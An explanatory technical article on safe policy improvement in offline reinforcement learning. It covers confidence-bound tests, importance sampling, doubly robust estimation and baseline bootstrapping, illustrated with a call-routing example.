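# Safe policy improvement and the trade-off between certified non-degradation and capability gain

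## What does a safe policy improvement guarantee promise?

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a computer learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. An organisation has a decision rule in use and a log of what happened under it. It wants a better rule but cannot try out candidates first, because a bad one would cost money or hurt people. A safe policy improvement method trains a new rule from the log alone and guarantees that, with high probability, the new rule is at most slightly worse than the old one.

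The demand for these guarantees comes from settings where a bad update does damage for a long time. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) mentions crop management and clinical tests, where outcomes can take years to appear, and software running on many separate devices that nobody can patch quickly. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) describes a manager in a company or hospital who will not deploy an untested policy without some assurance of how it compares with the current one.

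### A helpline as a decision problem

For example, a company might use software to route calls to its helpline. The *state* is the information the software has about a call at a given moment: its topic, how long the caller has waited, and which desks have already failed to help. The *action* is sending the call to the general team, a billing specialist or a technician. The *reward* is 1 if that desk solves the problem and 0 if it does not. An unsolved call comes back in a new state.

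A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the total reward from one run (here, one call), with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step. With γ = 0.95, the return is 1 if the problem is solved at the first desk, 0.95 at the second, and about 0.90 at the third. A policy's *value* is its average return over all calls. Researchers call the whole set-up, including the probabilities of moving between states, a Markov decision process.

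The company's current routing rule is the *baseline policy*. Months of calls handled under it have produced a log of states, actions and rewards. *Offline reinforcement learning* (called "batch" in older papers) means learning a policy from such a fixed log, without trying new routing on live callers.

### The guarantee in symbols

The guarantee has two settings: ζ (zeta), the admissible loss, and δ (delta), the failure probability.

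Pr( V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

V is a policy's value in the true environment, which nobody observes directly. If the baseline has a value of 0.80, ζ is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, the formula guarantees with at least 95% probability that the new routing rule has a value of at least 0.78. Over 10,000 calls, a shortfall of 0.02 is equivalent to leaving unsolved 200 calls that the first desk would have solved. In the remaining cases (at most 5%), the formula does not limit the loss.

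The 95% applies to the whole procedure of collecting a log and training a rule on it. If the company repeated that procedure many times, with a fresh log each time, the guarantee would allow at most one repetition in twenty to end with a rule below 0.78. Any particular rule, once trained, either meets that mark or doesn't. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) states explicitly that calling a policy safe describes our belief about it given the data, not a property of the policy itself. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian version, which holds the log fixed and spreads probability over the environments that might have produced it. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) instead writes the inequality for the true environment.

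Because ζ is usually above zero, "no worse" is only approximate. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call ζ a slack parameter and note that improvement is not guaranteed. Petrik and colleagues define a safe policy with no slack and instead use ζ for a guaranteed gain. Thomas and colleagues let the user choose any minimum performance level, which need not equal the baseline's value.

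The user also has less say over ζ than the formula suggests. The theory gives the amount of data needed for a chosen ζ, but *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) explains that these amounts are very large. People therefore often fix how many records an action needs before the method may change its probability, then compute the resulting ζ. The result can be a real loss in performance. Laroche and colleagues ran tests with a baseline already close to optimal and averaged the scores of the worst 1% of training runs. On a scale where the baseline scores 0 and the optimum 1, they count an average of −0.5 as still good because their theorem allows for a loss.

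### What "safe" leaves out

Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning an "overloaded term". Other researchers use it for systems that people can interrupt, for exploration in dangerous environments, or for controlling the randomness in an environment. In safe policy improvement, safety concerns the uncertainty from limited data, and the guarantee applies to average performance.

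A certificate based on average reward can be correct even when the new policy makes a disastrous mistake in rare cases. Suppose one call in 10,000 is from someone reporting a gas leak, and the new routing rule sends it to the billing desk. Under the reward above, that call scores 0, the same as an unanswered question about an invoice, and lowers the average by 0.0001. If the designer foresaw the case and subtracted 100 points for it, the average would fall by 0.01, still only half of ζ. If the rule also handled ordinary calls slightly better, the average could rise despite the mistake.

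Galesloot and colleagues raise this objection against baseline bootstrapping, which copies the baseline wherever data are scarce. These methods assume that the baseline is safe and set no lower bound on the safety of the policies they produce. In the Frozen Lake benchmark, a walker must reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid without falling into holes. With small datasets, the ordinary safe policy improvement methods learned policies that failed to reach the goal and also took unsafe actions. The proposed remedy is a *shield*, which removes any action whose worst-case chance of leading to an unsafe state is too high. A shield works only if someone has marked the unsafe states beforehand and knows which transitions are possible, and this information is not in a log of returns.

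The guarantee also assumes that the future will resemble the past. Thomas and colleagues warn that their probabilities are only approximate if the environment changes, as it would for a helpline whose company launches a new product. The guarantee covers only the reward as written down, and this limitation matters more when designers have to infer the reward from people's preferences.

### Doing nothing always passes

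If the new policy is the baseline itself, the inequality becomes V(baseline) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ, which holds with probability 1 for every ζ ≥ 0, whatever the log contains. *Behavior Prior Representation learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly notes that a policy's true and estimated improvements over itself are both zero, so the baseline is always available as a fallback.

So the guarantee by itself does not require any improvement over the old policy. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues returns "No Solution Found" when its statistical test fails, and the old policy stays in place. Simão and colleagues point out that at the strictest setting of baseline bootstrapping, the error is trivially zero because the algorithm can only reproduce the baseline.

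A badly designed check can reject even the baseline. Petrik and colleagues criticise the common practice of comparing a pessimistic estimate of the new policy with an optimistic estimate of the old one. Suppose the helpline's data are consistent with a baseline value anywhere between 0.75 and 0.85. If the baseline were proposed as its own replacement, the check would compare 0.75 with 0.85 and reject it. Comparing both policies in the same possible environment avoids this problem, because the baseline's difference from itself is then always zero.

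A method that always keeps the baseline never makes things worse, so counting only failures would rank it first. Any method should therefore be judged on both how often it returns a policy worse than the baseline and how often it returns a strictly better one. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates for single decisions between two actions, such as whether to treat a patient. Its algorithm can abstain on some cases, which leaves them to the baseline and earns a small bonus. A larger bonus leads it to abstain more often. On synthetic data with δ = 0.05, the algorithm returned a worse policy in at most 5% of more than 2,000 repetitions. From about 1,000 records upwards, it improved on the baseline more often than the alternatives, but with 500 records or fewer, a plain learner followed by the same test did better. Both rates come from simulations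 built by the algorithm's designers.

### The percentile criterion

If safety alone picks out nothing, something else has to reward improvement. The standard formulation is the *percentile criterion*, which Laroche and colleagues take from Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, and adapt to a comparison with a baseline:

maximise E[ V(π, M) ] over policies π,
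subject to Pr( V(π, M) ≥ V(baseline, M) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

M is the unknown environment, and both the expectation and the probability are taken over the environments that remain plausible given the data. The top line maximizes expected value, and the bottom line is the guarantee.

With the baseline still at 0.80 and ζ at 0.02, suppose routing rule A has an expected value of 0.88 and a 20% chance of breaching the permitted loss, while rule B has an expected value of 0.83 and a 3% chance. With δ = 0.05, the criterion selects B, which gives up 0.05 of expected value in exchange for the certificate. With δ = 0.25, it selects A. With δ = 0.01, neither rule qualifies, so the baseline stays in place.

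*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes the basic criterion as aversion to the risk that the model is wrong, and its optimisation as NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. Laroche and colleagues substitute an easier problem. They estimate a model from the frequencies in the log and put a margin of error around it. They then look for the policy with the highest value in the estimated model, among those that lose at most ζ relative to the baseline in every environment inside the margin.

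When a guarantee must hold in every plausible environment, the best policy may be a randomised one. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two possible environments, where the baseline earns 2 in the first and 1 in the second. One action earns 3 and 1, so it gains 1 in the first environment and nothing in the second. Another earns 2 and 2, so it gains nothing in the first and 1 in the second. Neither action alone guarantees a gain. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected gain of ½ in both environments, so some certified gains are available only to randomised policies.

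### Coverage and lucky samples

Choosing the best policy in the estimated model without the constraint is risky because the data may cover that policy poorly. *Coverage* is how well the data represent the situations and actions that a policy would produce. A log collected by the baseline covers the baseline well but may barely cover a policy that behaves differently. If the present rule sends password problems to the technician once in a thousand times, a log with 5,000 password calls holds about five examples of that choice.

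Sawarni and colleagues assume overlap, a simple form of good coverage in which each of the two actions had at least some fixed probability κ (kappa) of entering the data in every situation. Their main error bound grows with 1/κ², so if κ is halved, they need roughly four times as much data to get the same bound.

Without that assumption, choices that appear rarely in the log can look better than they are. Suppose the log contains forty combinations of situation and desk that occur only five times each, and that each has a true success rate of 60%, against 80% for the general team. The chance of five successes in five attempts is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so around three of the forty will show a perfect record by luck. An algorithm that treats the logged success rates as the true ones will send those calls to the desks with perfect records, lowering their chance of success from 80% to 60%. The harm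 comes from picking the action with the highest estimate, because this favours estimates that are too high.

Laroche and colleagues demonstrated this on a grid of 25 squares with four movement actions. A move went in the intended direction 75% of the time and otherwise slipped elsewhere. The baseline had a value of 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times, generating a new dataset and training on it each time. Unconstrained learning beat the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced catastrophic policies, at times even from very large datasets. Its average performance also did not rise steadily as the data grew. Some actions appeared only once or twice even in large datasets, and the learner exploited what the researchers call "chimaeras", advantages that existed only in the estimated model.

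A variation on the experiment supports coverage as the explanation. When the data for the same grid came from a policy that moved at random, every action appeared often, the erratic behaviour disappeared, and unconstrained learning became safe with 100 recorded runs. The quality of the baseline also matters. On randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, which is easy to beat, the unconstrained learner was among the best methods in both average performance and safety. The danger is greatest for an organisation whose present policy is already good.

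Theory guarantees little about how well an unconstrained learner will perform. Petrik and colleagues show that its return falls short of the optimum by at most 2γR/(1−γ)² times the largest error anywhere in the estimated model, where R is the largest possible reward. If even one action is missing from the log, that error can reach its maximum of 2. At γ = 0.95, the bound is then 1,520R, although the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 40R.

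### What a method must know about the baseline

Methods that copy the baseline policy where data is sparse need its action probabilities. Laroche and colleagues consider this a natural requirement, since the aim is to improve an existing policy, such as a dialogue system that experts designed. Methods that test a finished candidate policy need only a minimum performance level. In the method of Thomas and colleagues, this can be the baseline's measured average performance.

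In practice the gap is smaller than it sounds. To estimate from old data how a new policy would do, Thomas and colleagues reweight each recorded run by how much more or less likely the new policy was to produce it than the policy that collected it. This requires the action probabilities of the policies that collected the data, and the baseline was usually one of them. But the user can combine data from several policies and choose a floor that doesn't match the performance of any of them.

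Often nobody knows the baseline policy's action probabilities. A supervisor who routes calls by judgement, for example, leaves a record of choices but no formula, and Simão and colleagues mention dialogue systems and medicine as fields with this problem. They estimate the baseline by counting how often each action occurred in each state, and prove that a guarantee relative to the true baseline still holds, though it is weaker. The failure probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, where δ′ covers errors in the estimate, so 0.05 becomes 0.07 if δ′ is 0.01. The admissible loss also grows, by a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded runs. For a 25-state, four-action problem with rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.95, that extra term is still about 5 after 10,000 runs, which makes the guarantee useless where returns lie between 0 and 1. In their experiments, the loss was much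 smaller than this bound, and the estimated baseline performed nearly as well as the true one.

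## How does a high-confidence test decide whether a new policy may replace the old one?

High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI), published by Thomas and colleagues in 2015, learns a candidate policy from one part of the log and uses the rest to estimate how well the candidate would perform. It then computes a lower confidence bound, which should exceed the candidate's true value in at most a fraction δ of repetitions. The candidate replaces the baseline only if this bound reaches the user's floor, which is usually the baseline's measured performance.

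### Choosing a candidate on separate data

HCPI puts one fifth of the recorded runs into a training set and four fifths into a test set. This split avoids the problem of multiple comparisons. If an analyst tested two policies on the same records, each with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, and deployed whichever passed, the chance of a mistake could be as high as 10%. Searching through thousands of policies this way would make the 5% figure meaningless. HCPI therefore uses only the training set to choose a single candidate, then tests that candidate on the test set.

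Any learning algorithm could supply the candidate policy. Thomas and colleagues choose it by using the training data to predict the lower bound that the test would produce for each policy they consider, given the size of the test set. Among the policies predicted to pass, they take the one with the highest estimated value. If none is predicted to pass, they take the one with the highest predicted bound.

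With few records, this search overfits, finding a policy that looks excellent in training and then fails. The remedy is to search only mixtures of the old policy and a new one, with a parameter α that limits how far the mixture can move from the old policy. At α = 0.5, an action that the old policy takes with probability 0.4 can end up anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7. The value of α comes from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the training set and scores the result on the rest. The experiments used mountain car, a standard benchmark in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With the strictest of the three bounds, the test began approving improvements at 900 recorded runs without the restriction and at 400 with it.

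### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* is the standard name for HCPI's reweighting of old runs to judge a new policy. For a run of T steps, the weighted return is

X = R × [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) / π_old(a_T|s_T)]

R is the return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. The product of the ratios is the importance weight. The average of X over the test set is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value, meaning it is right on average over repeated samples.

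Suppose each of the helpline's calls about invoices ends after one desk. The old rule sends 80% of these calls to the general team, which solves 70%, and 20% to the billing specialist, who solves 90%. The new rule would send 40% to the general team and 60% to billing. A recorded call that went to billing gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and one that went to the general team gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted returns average 0.2 × 3 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.82, which is the new rule's true value. The old rule's value is 0.74.

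This estimate needs no model of the environment. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, count its independence from the number of states among its main strengths. It also works when the recorded state is incomplete, as long as both policies choose actions using only what the log contains. However, it can only reweight what the old policy did. If the new policy takes an action that the old one never took, the estimate comes out too low, which errs toward caution but can block a good policy.

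### Three ways to compute the lower bound

Thomas and colleagues offer three bounds, which differ in what they assume about the weighted returns.

The most cautious is a concentration inequality from Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. It caps every weighted return at some value c. Because the returns are never negative, capping can only lower their average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With n test runs and a sample variance of s² after capping, the bound is

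average − √( 2 ln(2/δ) s² / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

The algorithm uses a twentieth of the runs to choose c and computes the bound from the rest. The inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so the guarantee holds for any number of runs, provided the environment stays the same.

The second bound comes from Student's t-test and equals the average minus t·s/√n, where t is about 1.645 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. It assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. That becomes true as the sample grows, but Simão and colleagues point out that it is false with few runs.

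The bootstrap instead estimates the spread of the average from the data. It draws 2,000 new samples from the weighted returns, with replacement, computes the average of each, and takes a lower bound from the low end of these averages, with a correction for skew. This assumes that the observed returns are representative of those that could have occurred. In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016) note that the error rate of such a bound is only approximately δ, whereas a concentration inequality keeps it below δ, but they say the bootstrap needs an order of magnitude less data. Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm "semi-safe" when it uses the t-test or the bootstrap, because the guarantee depends on an assumption that is reasonable but false.

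Avoiding that assumption means subtracting a considerably larger margin from the average. With 2,500 test runs, a standard deviation of 1, a cap of 10 and δ = 0.05, the t-test subtracts 0.033 and the concentration inequality subtracts 0.089. The inequality would need about 11,500 runs to reduce its margin to 0.033.

Thomas and colleagues compared the error rates of a concentration inequality, a t-test and the bootstrap in 100,000 simulated trials, drawing from a skewed distribution meant to resemble weighted returns. The concentration bound never exceeded the true average. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and approached it as the sample grew, while the bootstrap's stayed close to 5% at every sample size from 20 to 2,000. A user who sets a 5% failure rate with the concentration inequality therefore gets a far lower one, but the test rejects some good policies as a result. In mountain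 car, the concentration test never approved a change from 50 recorded runs, while the bootstrap could approve improvements from the same number.

### The smallest gain the test can detect

A test can fail a good policy simply because the sample is too small. The chance that it passes a policy with a given true gain is its *power*. For a t-test with δ = 0.05 and 80% power, the number of test runs is roughly

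n = ( (1.645 + 0.842) × σ / gain )²

where σ is the standard deviation of the weighted returns and 0.842 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. In the invoice example σ is 1.04, so 1 is a realistic round figure. Detecting a true gain of 0.05 then takes (2.487/0.05)², or about 2,500 test runs. As the test set is four fifths of the log, the log needs about 3,100.

At 2,500 runs, the average has a standard error of 0.02, so the estimated gain must be above 0.033 for the lower bound to exceed the baseline. A policy that is truly better by 0.05 passes 80% of the time. With 500 runs, it would pass only about 30% of the time. If the true gain were 0.025, the test would need about 10,000 runs to reach the same 80% pass rate.

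The certified gain is also much smaller than the realised gain. In this example, the lower bound is on average only 0.017 above the baseline, which is about a third of the policy's actual improvement.

These calculations treat the baseline's value as known. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set the floor at an estimate of that value, which has its own error. If the estimate is 0.01 too low, a policy slightly worse than the baseline counts as acceptable. Some later methods remove this weakness by testing the difference between the two policies on the same records.

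### Why long runs cost so much

The importance weight is a product with one factor per step, so its spread grows very quickly with the length of a run. Suppose each step offers two actions, and the old policy takes the first 20% of the time while the new policy takes it 38% of the time. The weight for a step is then 1.9 for the first action and 0.775 for the second. Its second moment, the average of its square, is 0.2 × 1.9² + 0.8 × 0.775², or about 1.2.

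A second moment of 1.2 is harmless for a single step, but if the steps are independent, their second moments multiply. Ten steps give 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, and fifty give 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. The number of test runs needed rises in roughly the same proportion, so at fifty steps the 2,500 runs from the previous example become more than 20 million. Jiang and Li, as well as Simão and colleagues, describe this exponential growth as the main weakness of importance sampling.

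The weights still average 1, but a typical run's weight is much smaller. For example, a fifty-step run in which the rarer action occurs ten times, the expected number under the old policy, has a weight of about 0.02. Most of the average comes from a few runs with enormous weights, and a log of a few thousand runs will probably contain none of the largest. The estimate is therefore usually too low and occasionally far too high. Thomas and colleagues observe that the t-test is often too cautious on such data, but warn that its error rate can also exceed δ.

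The simulation of the three bounds doesn't cover weights that vary this much. It used a distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.7 times its mean, whereas the fifty-step weights here have a standard deviation of about 95 times their mean. The bootstrap's good record in that simulation is therefore weak evidence about how it performs on long runs.

### Why a distant candidate fails even when it is better

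A policy usually has to behave differently from the baseline to perform much better. But the more it differs, the more its importance weights vary and the larger the margin the test subtracts from its estimated return. The expected gain grows roughly in proportion to the size of the change, while over many steps the margin grows much faster.

In the fifty-step example, suppose the new policy has a true gain of 0.20 and that adopting a fraction of the change gives the same fraction of the gain. The table shows the expected average result of a t-test on 2,500 runs for three mixtures of the old and new policies. The calculation uses the second moment of the weights as the variance, which somewhat overstates the margin.

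| Share of the change adopted | Probability of the rarer action | True gain | Second moment over 50 steps | Margin subtracted | Average lower bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24.5% | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 29% | 0.10 | 11 | 0.111 | −0.011 |
| 100% | 38% | 0.20 | 9,100 | 3.1 | −2.9 |

Only the smallest change has a positive lower bound on its gain. The full change is four times as valuable, but its margin is so large that its lower bound is −2.9. That bound is uninformative because values lie between 0 and 1, so no change can have a gain below −1.

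This also explains why HCPI's candidate search, which favours policies expected to pass the test, tends towards policies close to the baseline when data are scarce. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a small α prevents overfitting but limits how good the best available policy can be.

### Reducing the variance with a model

One way to accept larger changes is to shrink the quantity that the weights multiply. The *doubly robust* estimator of Jiang and Li starts from a model's prediction of the return and uses importance sampling only to correct the prediction's errors. It works backwards from the end of each run:

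D_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × ( r_t + γ D_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t) )

Here ρ_t is the importance ratio for step t alone, and Q̂ is the predicted return after taking an action in a state. V̂ is the average of that prediction over the actions the new policy would choose. D is 0 after the last step, and D₁ is the estimate for the whole run. The weighted correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the predictions are poor, and the weights multiply only small errors if the predictions are good.

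In the invoice example, plain importance sampling gives a variance of 1.09, while the doubly robust estimator gives 0.20 with perfect predictions of each desk's success rate. To detect the new rule's gain of 0.08 with 80% power, the test would then need about 200 calls instead of about 1,050. The predictions must come from records outside the test set, but HCPI can use its existing training set, so it needs no additional data.

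Jiang and Li tested the doubly robust estimator for safe policy improvement in mountain car, with runs of 100 steps and a baseline that chose among three actions at random. They learned policies from part of the data and mixed them with the baseline in different proportions. They picked the mixture with the highest lower bound on performance, or kept the baseline if no bound exceeded its performance. The doubly robust estimator led to far larger gains than importance sampling, mainly because policies very different from the baseline could not pass the test with importance sampling.

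The learned policies in that experiment were mostly good, so any method that accepted more of them would have looked better. To check whether the methods would also accept bad policies, the researchers ran a second experiment with candidates deliberately trained to be as bad as possible. Over 5,000 runs with the same confidence setting, the doubly robust test was at least as safe as importance sampling. Both tests used the normal approximation because the researchers consider strict confidence intervals too pessimistic in practice.

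Mountain car is a favourable case because its movements involve no chance. A model can remove the variance that comes from the old policy's choice of actions, but not the variance from random outcomes. Jiang and Li prove this for the hardest setting, in which the state is the entire history of the run and nothing else is known about the environment. They show that every unbiased estimator in this setting has at least as much variance as the doubly robust estimator with perfect predictions. This minimum still contains the squared products of the weights, so when outcomes are random, the variance still grows with the length of the run.

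Simulating the new policy in a learned model instead of using the weights avoids that growth but introduces bias. Hanna and colleagues distinguish bias from missing data, which more data can remove, from bias caused by a type of model that cannot represent the real environment, which remains however large the log becomes. They derive an upper limit on the bias but find it too loose to subtract from the estimate in practice. Bootstrapping with such a model needs little data, but the resulting bound can be wrong even with unlimited data.

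### Testing while the data come in

All the bounds so far assume a sample size fixed in advance. In practice, a company might recompute the bound every night and deploy the new policy the first time the bound exceeds the floor. Each check is another chance for a bad policy to pass by luck, so the probability of a wrong approval rises above δ.

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) solves this problem for single-step decisions. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one computed after each new record. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of them contain the true value. The company can therefore check the interval as often as it likes and stop at any time, and the guarantee still holds.

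The construction uses an imaginary gambler, who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the new policy's gain over the old one is v. After each record, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ₁(w − 1) + λ₂(wr − r − v)

where w is the importance weight, r is the reward, and λ₁ and λ₂ are bets that the gambler fixed before seeing the record. If the gain really is v, both brackets average zero and the game is fair. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. The method rejects every value of v against which the gambler has become that rich. At δ = 0.01, the threshold is a hundred times the starting wealth.

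In *gated deployment*, the company keeps using the old policy while it evaluates the new one. It can switch once the data rule out every gain of zero or less. If the data instead rule out every positive gain, it can discard the new policy without any customer having experienced it.

Karampatziakis and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, with a reward for naming the digit correctly. The new policy was better by about 0.17. At δ = 0.01, the confidence sequence needed 657 records to approve it, averaged over five runs. A live A/B test, which lets each policy handle half the cases, needed 440. The confidence sequence took 217 more records but didn't expose anyone to an untested policy. The A/B test would have given the new policy 220 cases even if it had been worse.

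A gain of 0.17 is large, and the old policy took every action with at least 1% probability, which kept the weights at or below 100. With the same limit on each step of a longer run, the weights could reach 10,000 after two steps and a million after three. Confidence sequences also cover repeated looks at one candidate, but not a succession of new ones. Over k rounds of HCPI with fresh candidates, the failure probability can grow to kδ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original limit of 2δ to kδ.

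### Changing only the cases with clear evidence

Mixing the new policy with the baseline shrinks the change everywhere, even where the new policy is clearly better. The abstention algorithm of Sawarni and colleagues instead applies the new policy in full in some cases and uses the baseline in the rest. Where the two policies agree, their estimated difference is zero, so those cases add no noise to the comparison.

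For example, suppose a new treatment rule changes the decision for every patient, with a gain of 0.10 for 30% of them and nothing for the rest. The overall gain is 0.03. If each changed decision contributes a variance of 1, a t-test on 2,500 patients subtracts a margin of 0.033 from the estimated gain, so the average lower bound is below zero. If the rule instead leaves the other 70% to the baseline, the gain is still 0.03, but the variance falls to 0.3 and the margin to 0.018, so the average lower bound is positive.

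To find the cases worth changing, the algorithm uses half of its training data to pick the best rule from a limited class, such as short decision trees. It then collects all the rules that score nearly as well. It pairs the best rule with each of these and abstains wherever the two disagree, on the reasoning that the data are insufficient to decide those cases. It uses the other half of the data to select the pair with the highest estimated value, counting each abstention as the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus.

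The algorithm repeats this for several bonuses in increasing order, tests each resulting policy against the baseline on separate data, and returns the first that passes. The experiments used five bonuses, from 0 to 0.20. To keep the total chance of a wrong approval at 5%, each test is limited to a 1% chance, which raises the multiplier in the margin from 1.645 to 2.33. Each test therefore needs about 60% more records to have the same power as a single test at 5%.

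The earlier false-approval rate of at most 5% is based on more than 2,000 repetitions in total. The rate for any single setting is less certain, because Sawarni and colleagues give the number of repetitions per setting as 100 in their main text and 500 in an appendix. With 100 repetitions, an error rate near 5% has a standard error of about two percentage points. Each simulated patient needed only one decision and received each treatment with a probability of at least 10%, so no importance weight could exceed 10. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about long sequences of decisions.

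## How does baseline bootstrapping confine changes to what the data support?

The abstention algorithm leaves unclear cases to the baseline, but it handles only single decisions. In a sequence of decisions, changing the action in one state also affects which states come up later, and the log may contain little data on those. Methods for this harder problem estimate a model of the environment from the log and plan inside it. They depart from the baseline only where the model is reliable.

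### Maximising the worst-case gain

Petrik and colleagues turned this idea into an optimisation problem in 2016. Earlier methods either adopted a new policy as a whole or kept the baseline as a whole, even if the data were plentiful for some states and scarce for others. The alternative starts from a set Ξ (xi) of plausible environments. These stay close to the estimated model where there are many records and can differ widely from it where there are few. The aim is to find the policy with the largest gain over the baseline in the worst of these environments:

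maximise over π: min over M in Ξ of [ V(π, M) − V(baseline, M) ]

The researchers call this minimising *robust baseline regret*, where regret is the gain with its sign reversed. Keeping the baseline is always an option, so the worst-case gain of the best policy is never negative. If Ξ contains the true environment, which it does with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is at least as good as the baseline, with no allowance for even a small loss.

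One example has two states. In the first, the model is exact, and a better action would earn 1 more than the baseline's. In the second, the baseline already takes the best action, but it is unclear from the data whether that action earns 10 or loses 10. A policy that changes only the first action earns 11 or −9, while the baseline earns 10 or −10. A test that compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case would reject the change, because −9 is less than 10. The new formulation compares both policies in the same environment, where the gain is always exactly 1, so it accepts the change. Where the model is poor, a new action usually has a bad worst case, so the optimisation keeps the baseline's action.

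This approach also gives a better bound on how far the result can fall short of the optimum. The bound for unconstrained learning uses the largest model error anywhere, but Petrik and colleagues use two averages of the error, one over what the optimal policy does and one over what the baseline does. Errors in actions that neither policy takes therefore don't affect the bound.

The problem is NP-hard, and so is computing the worst-case gain of even one given policy. An imaginary adversary can find a policy's worst-case value by choosing the most damaging transitions in each state separately. To find the worst-case gain, the adversary needs one environment that is bad for the new policy and good for the baseline. If both policies pass through the same state, a choice that hurts one may also hurt the other, so the adversary can no longer treat the states separately.

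Petrik and colleagues therefore offer a shortcut that assumes the model has no errors about the baseline's own actions. The baseline's value is then the same in every plausible environment, and a computer can solve the remaining problem quickly. In a simulation of customers using a website, the shortcut clearly beat the other methods when data were scarce, based on averages over 40 runs.

Laroche and colleagues object that nobody has proved the shortcut safe. If the baseline takes every action at least occasionally, the shortcut treats the whole model as exact, which amounts to unconstrained learning. Adding a safety test would restore the guarantee, but the test consistently failed in their experiments, so they left the method out of their comparison.

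### Copying the baseline where records are few

Laroche and colleagues replaced the hard optimisation with a simple counting rule in safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline and is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap.

The user chooses a count threshold, N∧. The algorithm puts every state-action pair that appears fewer than N∧ times in the data into the *bootstrapped set*. The new policy must take those actions with the same probability as the baseline. In each state, the algorithm gives all the remaining probability to whichever other action has the highest value in the estimated model. This changes the values of earlier states, so the algorithm recomputes them and repeats the step until the policy stops changing. The final policy is provably the best in the estimated model among all policies that match the baseline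 on the bootstrapped set. The computation takes about as long as ordinary learning.

The table below shows an example with one state, four actions and a threshold of 20. The last three columns give each method's new action probabilities.

| Action | Baseline probability | Records | Estimated value | SPIBB | Relaxed variant | Unconstrained learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 500 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
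| B | 0.2 | 200 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 8 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Actions C and D each have fewer than 20 records, so SPIBB keeps their baseline probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. It gives the remaining 0.7 to B, which has the higher estimated value of the two actions with enough records. Unconstrained learning puts all the probability on C, which has the highest estimate but only eight records.

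Suppose C's true value is 0.5 and the other estimates are correct. In this state, the baseline policy is then worth 0.86, the policy from unconstrained learning 0.5, and the SPIBB policy 0.96. SPIBB's gain of 0.10 over the baseline comes entirely from moving a probability of 0.5 from A to B, so it doesn't depend on the true values of C and D.

The relaxed variant, written Π≤b, can lower the probability of a bootstrapped action but not raise it. It therefore drops D, which has a low estimated value, and keeps C's probability at 0.2. If the estimate for D is right, the gain doubles to 0.20. But that estimate comes from three records, and if D's true value is above 2.2, the relaxed variant does worse than the baseline. Laroche and colleagues give no safety guarantee for this variant.

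The example illustrates only the copying rule, not SPIBB's guarantee, which requires data that the baseline collected. If the baseline had collected all 711 records, C would have appeared about 140 times, so most of this log must come from some other policy.

### The improvement theorem

With probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy loses at most ζ relative to the baseline, where

ζ = [ 4V_max / (1 − γ) ] × √( (2/N∧) × ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ V(new, M̂) − V(baseline, M̂) ]

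|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is the largest possible size of a return, and M̂ is the estimated model.

The square root limits the model's error for a pair with exactly N∧ records. The product |S||A| appears because the limit must hold for every pair at once. The factor 2^|S| appears because each error concerns a whole distribution over next states, and the estimated probability of any of the 2^|S| possible sets of next states could be wrong. This factor makes the first term grow roughly with the square root of the number of states.

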